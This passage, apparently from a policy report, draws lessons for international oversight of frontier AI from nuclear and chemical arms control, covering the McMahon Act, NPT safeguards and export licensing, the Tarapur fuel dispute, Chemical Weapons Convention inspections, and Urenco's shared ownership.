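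The McMahon Act only partly explains this. Britain had announced its plutonium reactors before the Act passed, and Bennett describes a bias towards the bomb among ministers from August 1945. When Churchill told Parliament that November that he assumed Britain would make atomic bombs, nobody challenged him. Canada lost its access under the same law but never built a bomb. The Act removed the alternative of a joint programme, so Britain had to repeat work that its own scientists had helped to do in America. They remembered some of that work, and William Penney, who led the British project, began in 1947 by having his team write down the features of the American plutonium bomb.

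Britain also had uranium ore that the Americans needed. The two governments had split new ore equally since July 1946, and Britain was piling up more than it could use while the American programme ran short. Under a settlement of January 1948, the United States took most of the ore and agreed to exchange information in nine areas. The settlement left out Britain's right of consent to the use of the bomb and the clause that had let the president decide Britain's commercial rights. Arneson admits that the Americans then shared less than Britain wanted, and attributes this to the 1946 Act. Britain gained a little access to American information through its ore, which modestly supports Röttger's argument that Europe should secure access to American AI through bargaining power as well as contracts.

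In 1951, Congress allowed a first, narrow exchange of restricted data in *Public Law 235*. Britain tested its bomb in October 1952. In 1954, Congress replaced the general ban with a system of approved cooperation agreements, which later became a tool for controlling nuclear exports. Close collaboration with Britain on weapons resumed only in 1958, after the years when American secrets would have helped Britain most. By then Britain could manage without them. Its tests in the Pacific had demonstrated its technical competence, according to a British Academy publication.

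### Whether Stalin would have accepted any plan

The effect on the Soviet Union is much less clear. In August 1945, a year before the McMahon Act, Stalin began a crash programme to build a bomb, so the Act cannot have started it. A Soviet diplomat, A. A. Sobolev, told one of Baruch's aides in 1946 that his country wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. Forty years later Gromyko wrote that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that the failure had several causes, any of which might have been enough. They think the US administration had also lost hope by mid-1946 and kept negotiating for propaganda.

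Other historians have given more weight to American choices, and the evidence does not quite rule out their view. Gromyko added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. If so, Stalin may have refused partly because he doubted the American offer, and the staged plan gave him little reason to trust it. Molotov publicly condemned the plan as a way of preserving the American monopoly. The US government never considered concessions on the stages, so nobody found out how Stalin would have answered a plan in which both sides gave something up at the start. He would probably still have built the bomb, though this judgement rests more on his character than on evidence from the talks.

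The monopoly was also worth less than it seemed. Two senior American science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had advised in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test. This surprised most American military planners, perhaps because they had found the consultants' guess of five to 20 years more reassuring.

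### Where the comparison with AI fails

Atomic energy was a state project from the start. In 1946 Congress mostly moved plants from the army to a civilian agency, and few private owners had anything to lose. If Congress nationalized AI companies too and paid compensation, OpenAI and Anthropic alone would cost about $1.8 trillion at their 2026 valuations. Their investors and employees could also lobby against a treaty, which no atomic company could do in 1946.

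AI has no equivalent of uranium, a single rare material so essential that the consultants could treat any unauthorised mine as a danger signal. Advanced chips come closest, but businesses everywhere use them for harmless work. A trained model, unlike plutonium, can also be copied.

There was no market for atomic power in 1946 either. Britain lost information that it wanted for future plants, whereas foreign users of Fable 5 lost a service they already relied on. Those users could switch to a Chinese model within days, while Britain took almost six years to get from deciding to build a bomb to testing one. An ally that the United States cuts off from AI may therefore respond faster than Britain did, by switching suppliers instead of building its own model.

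Zaidi and Dafoe add that additional bombs have little military value once a country can retaliate after a nuclear attack, whereas there is no obvious point at which better AI stops being useful. That would make it harder for countries to settle for equality. But Zaidi and Dafoe also think that today's great powers know more about each other than Washington and Moscow did, and that their interests are less opposed.

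The blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (Signore Galilei, 2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement of AI rules may be more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. Nuclear history offers some support. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which states created in 1957, came to rely on inspecting plants that governments and companies still owned, rather than taking over the world's mines and reactors. The consultants had thought inspection could not work by itself.

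## The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the licensing of nuclear exports

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, relies on inspections of the kind that the consultants of 1946 had thought inadequate. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nobody diverts material from civil nuclear plants to weapons. The United States helped spread these inspections by making them a condition of its nuclear exports. In 1978 it used its export licences to impose new conditions on customers who already had agreements, with much worse results.

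### What the members promised

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* (1968) defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which means the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Article I bars these states from giving nuclear weapons to anyone or helping other countries make them. Article II requires all other members not to make or acquire them.

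Article III obliges the members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, the accounting and inspections by which the IAEA checks that they are keeping their promise not to acquire them. Safeguards cover all nuclear material in peaceful activities on a state's territory, under its jurisdiction or "carried out under its control anywhere", whoever owns the material. If plutonium disappears from a private power company's plant, the government has to answer for it, so it needs a law that makes companies measure their material, report it and admit inspectors. The standard safeguards agreement requires each state to run a national accounting system for this purpose. The treaty system therefore combined international inspection with national control of companies, as one would expect if governments need such control to keep their promises.

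In return, Article IV recognises every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits those with the technology to share it. Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament. Article X allows a member to leave with three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests.

The disarmament promise has been the hardest to enforce, because it has no deadline and no inspectors. In May 2026 the treaty's five-yearly review failed for the third consecutive time. The talks deadlocked over Iran, according to *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026). *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (Geo News, 2026) reported that negotiators had also dropped a call for the United States and Russia to replace their last treaty limiting nuclear arsenals, which expired in February. Six months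 later, *The fault lines that persist six months on from the 2026 Non-Proliferation* (Khotcholava, 2026) still found divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses of nuclear energy. The treaty remains in force without an agreed review, but states that renounced nuclear weapons have less reason to accept stricter inspections when the states that kept them make so little progress on disarmament.

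### Balancing the books

Safeguards start with a declaration. A government tells the IAEA what nuclear material it has and where, and gives it the designs of the plants. Each plant then keeps accounts much as a bank does. The material that should be there at the end of a period is

opening stock + receipts − shipments.

Inspectors compare the amount of nuclear material a plant should have with the amount they measure. Suppose a plant starts the year with 200 kilograms of plutonium, receives 1,000 and ships 950. It should have 250 left. If inspectors find 246, the missing 4 kilograms could be due to theft or a mistake. A 1 per cent error in measuring the receipts would amount to 10 kilograms. A bomb takes about 5 to 10 kilograms of plutonium, according to *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act Of 1978 Should Be Selectively Modified* (1981), a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

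Accounting for nuclear material is not enough at plants that handle a lot of plutonium. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a paper on access to AI models, describes the other measures, which are routine and special inspections, and seals and cameras that show whether anyone has moved material between visits. If the IAEA's governing board finds that a state has broken its agreement, it can refer the case to the UN Security Council, where the five nuclear-weapon states each have a veto.

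For the treaty's first two decades, inspectors mostly checked what governments had declared. Iraq, a member of the treaty, took advantage of this in the 1980s to work on enriching uranium in secret. Some of the work took place at a site that inspectors regularly visited, in buildings they had no access to. They learned how large the programme was only after Iraq lost the Gulf War of 1991.

In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that gives inspectors wider access. A state that accepts it also reports on its uranium mines, its research on the nuclear fuel cycle and its factories for items such as centrifuge parts, even if they hold no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site at short notice, usually 24 hours, and take swabs that reveal tiny traces of uranium or plutonium. Governments that accepted the protocol had to extend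 their reporting laws to companies that had never handled nuclear material. The protocol is voluntary, and some states with nuclear programmes have refused it.

### Why Washington opened its own power stations

Inspections apply only to states without nuclear weapons, and this worried West Germany and Japan, which had ambitious nuclear industries. Foreign inspectors might learn their companies' industrial secrets or interrupt production, while American and British competitors would face no inspections.

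In December 1967, during the treaty negotiations, President Johnson offered to let the IAEA inspect all American nuclear plants except those with direct significance for national security. Britain made a similar offer two days later. Johnson could commit private power companies to inspections because none of them could run a reactor without a federal licence. The offers were meant to show that American and British companies would face the same inconvenience as companies in other countries. The inspections themselves did little to prevent the spread of weapons, since both countries already had the bomb.

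The offer helped, but it did not end the complaints. West Germany ratified the treaty only in 1975 and Japan in 1976. Officials in both countries still told GAO around 1980 that American nuclear policy discriminated against them. In practice the IAEA has inspected only a few plants in the nuclear-weapon states, because it prefers to spend its limited budget where inspections could reveal a new weapons programme.

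### Selling reactors with inspectors attached

The United States began to spread inspections long before the treaty. In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace, a programme to share civil nuclear technology with countries that promised not to use it for weapons. By the end of 1955 the United States had negotiated 22 cooperation agreements. American officials carried out the inspections at first, but in 1963 the United States began to transfer the job to the IAEA.

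Buyers accepted these terms partly because they had few other suppliers to choose from. American companies supplied 86 per cent of the reactor capacity exported to non-communist countries between 1970 and 1973. Financing was another reason. In 1963 India could have bought French reactors without safeguards for its first nuclear power station, at Tarapur near Bombay. It chose American reactors with partial safeguards because the US export bank offered a favourable loan, according to the Wilson Center's *From the Peaceful Atom to the Peaceful Explosion*.

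The Non-Proliferation Treaty then made the American practice a common rule. Article III forbids every member to supply nuclear material or specialised equipment to a state without nuclear weapons unless safeguards cover the material. But the rule did not bind suppliers outside the treaty, such as France, and it allowed members to sell even the most dangerous technology under safeguards.

In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The next year West Germany agreed to sell Brazil reactors, along with plants for enriching uranium and for chemically separating plutonium from used fuel (reprocessing). The United States had refused to export enrichment technology, and GAO found that this refusal strongly influenced Brazil's decision to buy from West Germany.

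Seven governments, including the United States, the Soviet Union and France, began meeting in London in 1975 to prevent this. By 1977 the group, which became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, had 15 members and had agreed on guidelines that called for safeguards on listed exports and restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants. Each government applies the guidelines, which are not a treaty, through its own export licences, so they depend entirely on national licensing power. They also make that power easier to use, because a government that refuses a sale has less reason to fear that another member will make it instead.

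### New conditions on old agreements

Congress wanted more than the guidelines and passed the *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978*. A foreign buyer of American fuel already needed a cooperation agreement between the two governments, a supply contract and an export licence. Congress attached its new conditions to the licence, so they also applied to deliveries under agreements signed years or decades earlier.

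Two conditions caused most of the trouble. A buyer had to obtain American consent before reprocessing fuel from the United States. After a transition of up to two years, a country without nuclear weapons also had to accept safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities (full-scope safeguards), even if only one of its plants used American supplies.

In the same Act Congress promised to "confirm the reliability of the United States" as a supplier and told the president to negotiate an international fuel authority that would guarantee supplies to countries with good records. GAO found three years later that the guarantees had not materialised or were not much of an incentive. The president also had to renegotiate the existing cooperation agreements. By early 1981 the United States had revised four, with Australia, Canada, Indonesia and the IAEA, none of which anyone considered a serious proliferation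 risk. It had not revised its agreements with seventeen other countries.

Euratom, the European Community's atomic energy organisation, had not done so either. Its agreements with the United States dated from 1958 to 1960 and gave Washington no general veto over reprocessing. Congress offered Euratom a temporary exemption if it agreed within 30 days to renegotiate. Euratom refused, and on 9 April 1978 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the independent American agency that issues the licences, stopped approving exports to any of the nine member countries.

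The Europeans objected to the unilateral change and also disagreed with its aim. Britain and France had invested heavily in reprocessing, and several members wanted plutonium to fuel future reactors because they had little uranium of their own. President Carter had postponed commercial reprocessing in the United States, which had far more domestic energy. In July Euratom said it was ready for "discussions", a word it chose to avoid agreeing to negotiations, and exports resumed on the 20th after a stoppage of more than three months.

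Starting in 1980, presidents extended Euratom's exemption one year at a time. European governments saw even these yearly waivers as a breach of a binding agreement, according to the article *Atomic rumblings*, and they responded coolly when Washington offered approvals lasting up to 30 years. Japan accepted a long-term arrangement. Its later agreement gave blanket approval for reprocessing within the country, although GAO thought Congress had expected officials to apply the law's standards systematically to such requests. According to Brookings' *U.S. Law, Advance Consents for Reprocessing and the “Timely Warning” Standard* (2022), the executive branch steadily dismantled the restrictions from 1978 to 1996, which left Washington with little control over reprocessing in Japan or Europe.

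### Fuel for Tarapur

India was a harder case because it had already tested a nuclear device and refused to join the treaty. The United States had agreed in 1963 to supply enriched uranium for the Tarapur plant for 30 years. India accepted safeguards there but not at some of its other plants, so it could not meet the new condition.

In September 1978 India asked for 19.8 tonnes of fuel, and a year later it asked for about the same amount again. The American government held up both requests while it pressed for wider safeguards. In 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission maintained that the condition applied, but President Carter overruled it in June. The Christian Science Monitor's *India pleased with plans by US to sell it uranium* (1980) explained that the State Department wanted closer ties with India at the time because of the conflicts in Afghanistan and Iran. The House of Representatives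 voted 298 to 98 to block the exports, but the Senate supported the president by 48 votes to 46, which was enough to let them go ahead.

India's foreign minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, told parliament that only one of the two shipments had arrived (Rajya Sabha, *Oral Answers to Questions*, 1982). He argued that a 1978 law could not change a 1963 agreement. The Americans answered that Congress would not let them deliver. In Putnam's terms, they were pointing to a small win-set, but the United States had already made the deal, so India took this as a broken promise.

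In July 1982 the United States proposed that France supply the fuel while the rest of the 1963 agreement stayed in force. France had no objection to India reprocessing the used fuel, but it wanted safeguards to continue after the agreement ended in 1993, and India refused. France and India settled in November, hours before President Mitterrand arrived in India. A French spokesman said orders for Mirage fighter aircraft might follow, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *France, India negotiate arms and trade deals* (1982). The first French fuel arrived in May 1983.

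The United States itself arranged for France to take over as supplier, so this was not a case of a competitor undercutting American restraint. If the agreement had collapsed, India might have claimed that it could use the plutonium in Tarapur's used fuel as it liked. With France as supplier, the inspections continued and the president did not have to ask Congress for another exception. In 1983 American officials also looked for other countries that could sell India safety parts for the plant, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Shultz pledges India parts for A-unit if it needs them* (1983). The arrangement kept the safeguards, but it also showed other buyers that an American promise to supply fuel for 30 years could fail halfway through.

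### Buyers with other choices

Many of those buyers were already worried. The American share of reactor exports fell to 45 per cent in 1974–77 and 39 per cent in 1978–80. The Act cannot have caused most of this decline, which came before it passed. European companies had learned to build reactors, some of them with American licences, and in 1974 the United States had stopped taking new enrichment orders, a decision West Germans considered capricious. GAO could not separate the Act's effect from these other causes.

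Individual purchases show that customers worried about fuel supplies and export licences. According to the US Commerce Department, Argentina chose a reactor that runs on natural uranium partly to avoid depending on anyone for enriched fuel. South Korea kept buying from the American company Westinghouse but insisted on a right to cancel if export licences came late. Taiwan, which had bought all six of its earlier reactors from American companies, invited international bids for two more in 1980. It wanted each bidder's government to commit to issuing the licences and to assure enriched fuel for the plant's 40-year life.

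These countries wanted guarantees from governments because they had learned that a contract with a company was not enough. European critics of the Fable 5 order reached a similar conclusion in 2026. Some of the countries also wanted suppliers that no single government could block, and one result was Urenco, a jointly owned European enrichment company.

### When other suppliers followed

The condition that India rejected eventually became a common rule. In 1977, a year before the American law, Canada began to withhold uranium from countries without full-scope safeguards. The Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted the same condition in 1992, after inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret programme. France applied it to India when the Tarapur arrangement ended in October 1993. India again had to find another supplier, and got fuel from China, which was outside the group, and later from Russia, a member.

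Full-scope safeguards spread more easily than the American veto over reprocessing because they were less disruptive. By 1981, 112 countries without nuclear weapons had already promised to accept such safeguards by joining the treaty, so a supplier that required them lost only a few customers. A veto over reprocessing threatened billions in investment in Europe and Japan and would have let the United States decide how its allies used their fuel. Timing also mattered, because the suppliers agreed on common rules after the shocks of 1974 and 1991, when they shared a fear. Those rules were mostly for future sales, whereas Congress applied the Act of 1978, which also followed a shock, to existing agreements and consulted nobody abroad.

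In September 2008 the suppliers' group exempted India from some of its guidelines at the request of President George W. Bush's administration, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*. The exemption waived the condition that had earlier stopped American deliveries to Tarapur. India agreed to separate its civil reactors from its military ones and to place the civil ones under safeguards, but it stayed outside the treaty and kept its weapons.

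Supporters could say that inspectors gained access to more Indian reactors than before. But India obtained civil nuclear technology without giving up its nuclear weapons, while other countries had given up such weapons partly to get that technology. The exemption also left trade with India almost entirely to each government's judgement. Other suppliers signed agreements with India, but American companies had still not begun nuclear trade there well after the exemption. The United States sought approval from the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which decides by consensus, so every member had to accept the change. Seeking an exemption this way damages an agreement less than ignoring the rule, though smaller states could hardly expect to get one.

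### Uranium and software

Many researchers and politicians have proposed an AI agency modelled on the IAEA. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which defends the idea, identifies three main criticisms: that the leading states disagree about how dangerous frontier AI is, that software is intangible, and that the IAEA has failed. It answers the third by citing assessments that the agency has done very well at building agreement on safeguards, promoting nuclear energy and watching for violations. The agency's reach has grown since its first safeguards, which covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and 178 of the UN's 193 members now belong to it. But it failed for years to detect Iraq's secret programme.

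The objection about software is stronger. Inspectors can count centrifuges and detect traces of uranium, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out, but they have no comparable way to measure what an AI system can do or intends. Checking for missing material also works only because uranium cannot be in two places at once, whereas someone can copy a model's weights without removing anything from the original server.

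The ability to copy AI models also weakens export licences. A reactor needs new fuel regularly, so the fuel supplier can reconsider whether to supply it each time. A developer can likewise cut off people who use a model through its servers, but a user who has downloaded published weights can keep running the model without the developer.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes the prominent role of non-state actors in AI. Nuclear power also involves private companies, but a reactor is large, expensive and easy to find, whereas a frontier model can have millions of private users. The treaty's principle that a state answers for everything under its jurisdiction could still apply to the few developers that train the largest models, but no government could realistically answer for everything that people do with those models afterwards.

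AI also has no agreed line between civil and dangerous use. Most power reactors of the kind the United States exported run on uranium enriched to 3 or 4 per cent, while a bomb needs about 90 per cent, a difference that is measurable with an instrument. An AI model that finds flaws in software can help users either repair or exploit them. In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government could not agree on whether a single jailbreak had made Fable 5 dangerous.

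A suppliers' club might be easier to copy than the inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union helped found the nuclear suppliers' club during the Cold War, because neither wanted more countries to have the bomb, and they could restrain their exports without inspecting each other's arsenals. Today nearly all frontier developers are in the United States and China, so even fewer governments would have to agree on which models are too dangerous to release. But China's developers win foreign users by publishing their weights, and Beijing might ask what it would get for restraining them, especially while Washington restricts China's supply of chips.

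## The Chemical Weapons Convention and the inspection of private industry

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague visit private factories that make solvents, dyes and medicines. The convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons, and 193 states had joined by December 2025. The last declared stockpile was destroyed in 2023, according to *Chemical weapons and security threats*, a summary by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). No other treaty reaches as far into private companies, so the convention is the closest precedent for inspecting frontier AI developers.

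### Which factories have to report

The Convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, according to how useful they are for weapons and how much industry needs them. A fourth group covers plants that make large amounts of other organic (carbon-based) chemicals, because the same equipment could make poisons. The UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016), a guide for companies, gives the rules for each group:

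| Group | Examples | Sites open to routine inspection | Minimum notice | Longest inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: almost no peaceful use | Sarin, VX | Every declared production site | 24 hours | No limit |
| Schedule 2: limited commercial use | Thiodiglycol | Over 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes a year, depending on the chemical | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3: large commercial use | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Over 200 tonnes a year | 120 hours | 24 hours |
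| Other organic chemicals | Many industrial products | Over 200 tonnes a year | 120 hours | 24 hours |

The amount of a chemical that makes a plant subject to routine inspection is generally ten times the amount that a company must declare, according to *Thresholds*, by India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention. The OPCW therefore knows of many plants that it has no routine right to visit.

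Each member has to pass implementing legislation and set up a national authority, an office that deals with the country's companies and with the OPCW. Britain's authority collects information from about 350 organisations a year, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). In 2025 it also licensed 11 organisations to make, hold or use Schedule 1 chemicals for research or medicine. The whole country may hold no more than one tonne of these chemicals.

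### One plant, from law to inspection

Thiodiglycol is a solvent for inks and dyes, and a chemist could also make mustard gas from it. If a plant in England made 15 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year, the Chemical Weapons Act 1996 would oblige the owner to report the plant's output, keep records and admit inspectors. The national authority would send the plant's figures to the OPCW within 90 days of the end of each year, and a forecast for the next year at least 60 days before it begins.

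The OPCW chooses sites with an algorithm that weighs the risk each plant poses and the time since its last inspection. A British company with a Schedule 2 site can expect an inspection there every three or four years. When the OPCW announces an inspection, the national authority telephones the company immediately. Two to four inspectors fly to an approved airport, where British officials check their passports and equipment. Two officials and a technical adviser from Porton Down, the government's defence laboratory, stay with the inspectors throughout the visit.

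At the plant, managers explain what they make, and the inspectors propose what to see. The inspectors may ask to see control rooms, warehouses, disused buildings and even first-aid rooms, since unusual air filters or medicines could indicate work with something far more poisonous. Then they check the plant's records, much as nuclear inspectors do. If the plant began with no stock, made 45 tonnes in three years, sold 38, used 5 and lost 1 as waste, the warehouse should hold 1 tonne. Occasionally the inspectors also ask for samples, which the plant's staff take while the inspectors watch.

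Within a day of finishing, the inspectors draft a report, and the company and officials can suggest corrections. Officials then check that the inspectors have erased their hard drives. Inspectors often find small errors, such as an outdated company name. The most serious finding is an "uncertainty", which means the inspectors could not account for the chemicals or did not see enough of the site to rule out a Schedule 1 agent. This finding casts doubt on Britain's compliance in front of every other member, and Britain can prosecute the company for it. Such findings are very rare, and none of the five inspections in Britain in 2025 left an issue unresolved.

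### Why chemical companies agreed

While diplomats were negotiating the treaty, several governments held trial inspections at working chemical plants. These let companies see what a visit would involve and which secrets it might expose. The rules that followed allow managed access, in which a company may cover equipment, log off computers or let inspectors pick a few documents at random from a sensitive file. The British guide warns companies to use these measures sparingly, because routine concealment arouses suspicion and the company still has to show it is complying.

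The U.S. Congress' *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* (1998) gives companies more protection. A company that loses trade secrets through an inspection can sue the US government, which must disprove the claim once the company has made a basic case. Anyone who leaks such secrets, including an international inspector, can face five years in prison. An FBI agent accompanies every inspection, but employees of the federal environmental and workplace-safety agencies are not allowed to attend, so companies need not fear that a weapons inspection will lead to a pollution fine.

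The treaty's trade penalties gave companies a reason to support it. Amy Smithson explained in *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban* (Issues in Science and Technology, early 1998) that from 2000 automatic penalties would cut non-member countries off from the market in chemicals with military uses. American companies would have lost access to that market if the United States had not joined. The American chemical industry supported ratification, and the Senate approved the treaty five days before it came into force.

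The companies also had little to lose, because they didn't sell nerve gas. The treaty required paperwork and an occasional inspection, but they could keep making nearly all their products.

### What Congress held back

Congress wrote three exemptions into the 1998 act that implements the convention. The president may refuse any inspection that "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States". Inspectors may not send samples to laboratories abroad. Companies do not have to report mixtures with less than 10 per cent of a Schedule 2 chemical or less than 80 per cent of a Schedule 3 chemical, or accept routine inspections for them. An American plant could therefore make 1,000 tonnes of a liquid containing 9 per cent thiodiglycol, a Schedule 2 chemical, without declaring it. The liquid would contain 90 tonnes of thiodiglycol, nine times the amount that makes a plant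 subject to inspection.

Smithson thought the presidential refusal directly contradicted what the United States had promised. According to Britain's official guide for companies, by contrast, treaty members cannot refuse an inspection or sampling, and samples may go to foreign laboratories as a last resort. Smithson also pointed out that the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the chemical industry had all accepted the treaty's inspection rules, so some in Congress were demanding protection that those organisations had not thought necessary.

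The Clinton administration accepted the exemptions as part of a deal with Senate leaders to get the treaty ratified. The treaty's supporters hoped to soften the exemptions in talks between the House and the Senate, but they had no chance to do so because Congress put the bill unchanged into a large spending law, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002). The president's right to refuse an inspection is still in the U.S. Code.

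Tucker wrote in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2001) that the exemptions had been corrosive and that India and Russia had taken steps to copy them. Tucker doesn't describe those steps, so this is only modest evidence that the exemptions spread. The harm from American delay is much clearer. The United States declared its chemical plants in May 2000, three years late, because Congress had been slow to pass the law and agencies had argued over which should be in charge. Until then inspectors could not make routine visits to American plants, and European companies received most of the inspections. In 1999 European governments refused to accept any more until the United States complied. Iran, which was also late, could point to the American example.

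When inspections of American plants did begin, U.S. officials defined the sites so narrowly that inspectors could not confirm the absence of banned chemicals. The companies were generally willing to compromise, but the government was not. The OPCW responded by inspecting the same companies repeatedly. The U.S. government had firm authority over its companies, and it made them less open to inspectors than they were willing to be.

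### The inspection that nobody requests

Any member can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member state, declared or not. The inspected state gets 12 hours' notice. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council, made up of member governments, vote within 12 hours to stop it. No member had requested one by July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). By then, 51 members had not named an airport where inspectors could arrive, although the treaty requires them to.

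Governments have suspected violations without asking for an inspection. American officials told Congress that Iran held several thousand tonnes of chemical agents, yet the United States did not request one. Tucker suggests that it may have wanted to protect its intelligence sources or feared that Iran would demand an inspection in return. In March 2026 France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Britain chose a milder procedure than inspection and jointly asked Russia for clarification. Russia replied eight days later (the exchange appears in the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026)).

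*Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a study of lessons for AI from earlier agreements, nevertheless counts the power to conduct challenge inspections among the reasons for the treaty's effectiveness. That power may have deterred some cheating, but no government has used it in 28 years, so it can do little to deter a determined state. It is also still unknown how a president would use the American exemption against a request for such an inspection.

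Governments committed the worst known violations. According to SIPRI, Syria joined in 2013, declared a weapons programme and then used chemical weapons several times from 2014 onwards. In the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, in November 2026, Britain accused Russia of using riot-control agents on the battlefield in Ukraine and called it the gravest threat to the Convention. Routine visits to companies are of little use against a state that has decided to cheat. This supports the earlier argument that, once companies mostly obey, a rival has more reason to worry about a secret state programme.

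### The biological treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, also bans a whole class of weapons, but it has no inspections. In the mid-1990s the US government wanted to add inspections modelled on the chemical treaty's, according to *Senate Executive Report 104-33*. Negotiators had a draft protocol by July 2001, but a new US administration rejected it. American officials said it would not catch cheats and would endanger biodefence work and companies' confidential information.

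Congress had raised similar fears about chemical inspections, but the United States joined the chemical treaty and limited what inspectors could do. Several differences may explain why biological inspections had a different outcome. Chemical inspectors can look for tonnes of a listed substance, whereas someone can grow a dangerous quantity of bacteria from a tiny sample. A drug company's trade secret may be the organism itself, so covering it up would leave an inspector with little to examine. Countries that stayed out of the chemical treaty also risked losing trade, while the biological treaty was already in force and American companies lost nothing when the protocol failed. The US government itself rejected the draft, so weak control over companies does not explain the failure.

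### Inspecting a company that works for the state

An AI agreement could adopt the national authority and the two-level thresholds without much difficulty. A developer might declare every training run above 10<sup>25</sup> operations and admit inspectors for those above 10<sup>26</sup>. The national authority could be small, because there are far fewer frontier developers than chemical plants. But the domestic law has to be in place when the treaty takes effect. A three-year delay was awkward for the chemical treaty, and in AI it would span several generations of models.

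The convention's trade penalties would be harder to copy for AI. Members could refuse to sell advanced chips to non-members, but the United States already restricts China's supply, so China would gain from joining only if Washington relaxed its controls. Managed access also works less well for AI. A chemical company can hide its production method and still let an inspector test for sarin, but an AI inspector may need to study the training process and the model, which are the developer's most valuable secrets. In this respect AI is closer to biology than to chemistry. A limit on training would also restrict AI companies' main product, so they would have a stronger reason to resist than chemical companies had.

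State ownership does not by itself keep inspectors out. Two of the five British inspections in 2025 took place at Porton Down, which the government owns. But the treaty explicitly provides for the facilities inspected there, one for small amounts of Schedule 1 chemicals and one for old weapons. A private developer with secret defence contracts is a harder case. Few chemical plants do work so sensitive that a president could plausibly refuse an inspection, but Anthropic's engineers have worked inside the National Security Agency and OpenAI has a deal with the Pentagon. If an AI treaty copied the American exemption of 1998, the most important American sites could be closed to inspectors.

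A government that is a major customer could help inspectors by buying only from developers that agree to admit them. The 1998 American law that implements the convention largely rules this out for chemicals. It forbids agencies to make a contractor give up any constitutional right for the convention's purposes, which would include the right to insist on a search warrant. If an owner opposes a challenge inspection, the government needs a criminal warrant based on probable cause, and the suspicions of the country that requested the inspection might not be enough for an American judge. Congress could leave the rule about contractors out of an AI law, although courts might still limit what the government could demand.

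If a government owned shares in an AI developer, its officials would have an investment to protect as well as secrets. Ownership would probably matter less than defence work, since American officials obstructed chemical inspectors without owning shares in the plants. The choice of department to house the national authority may matter more. Britain put its authority in the energy department, and an AI authority could likewise be independent of the ministries that buy models or hold shares in developers. But the British inspection team's technical adviser comes from the defence laboratory, and an AI authority might also have to borrow its experts from the agencies with the most secrets to protect.

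## Urenco and Intelsat, companies owned by several governments

Governments that own a company together depend less on inspectors, because their own directors and officials can tell them what it is doing. Urenco, which enriches uranium for nuclear power stations, has had British, Dutch and German owners since 1971. The United States and its allies founded Intelsat in 1964 to run a worldwide system of communications satellites. Each was a modest version of the international ownership that American consultants proposed for atomic plants in 1946. Intelsat in particular has become a model for plans to develop AI jointly.

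### A veto for each country

Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany signed the Treaty of Almelo in March 1970. The text, in the UK government's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971), gives each country the right to an equal interest in the joint companies. A government can hold its third itself or nominate a business to hold it. Britain and the Netherlands each hold a third through a state company, and two German utilities, E.ON and RWE, split the remaining third equally.

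A Joint Committee with one representative from each government supervises the companies. It decides everything unanimously, so any one government can block a proposal. The committee must approve any export of centrifuges or enriched uranium from the three countries, any licensing of the technology to outsiders, the site of any major plant and any change in who owns the companies. It can also issue directives that the companies must carry out. A government may leave with a year's notice after the first ten years, but the safeguards and secrecy rules continue until the parties agree on replacements.

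The German government has therefore had the same veto as its partners, even though private companies have held the German shares. Its power comes from the treaty, so owning Germany's entire third of the company would not give it more votes on the committee.

### What Khan learned in Amsterdam

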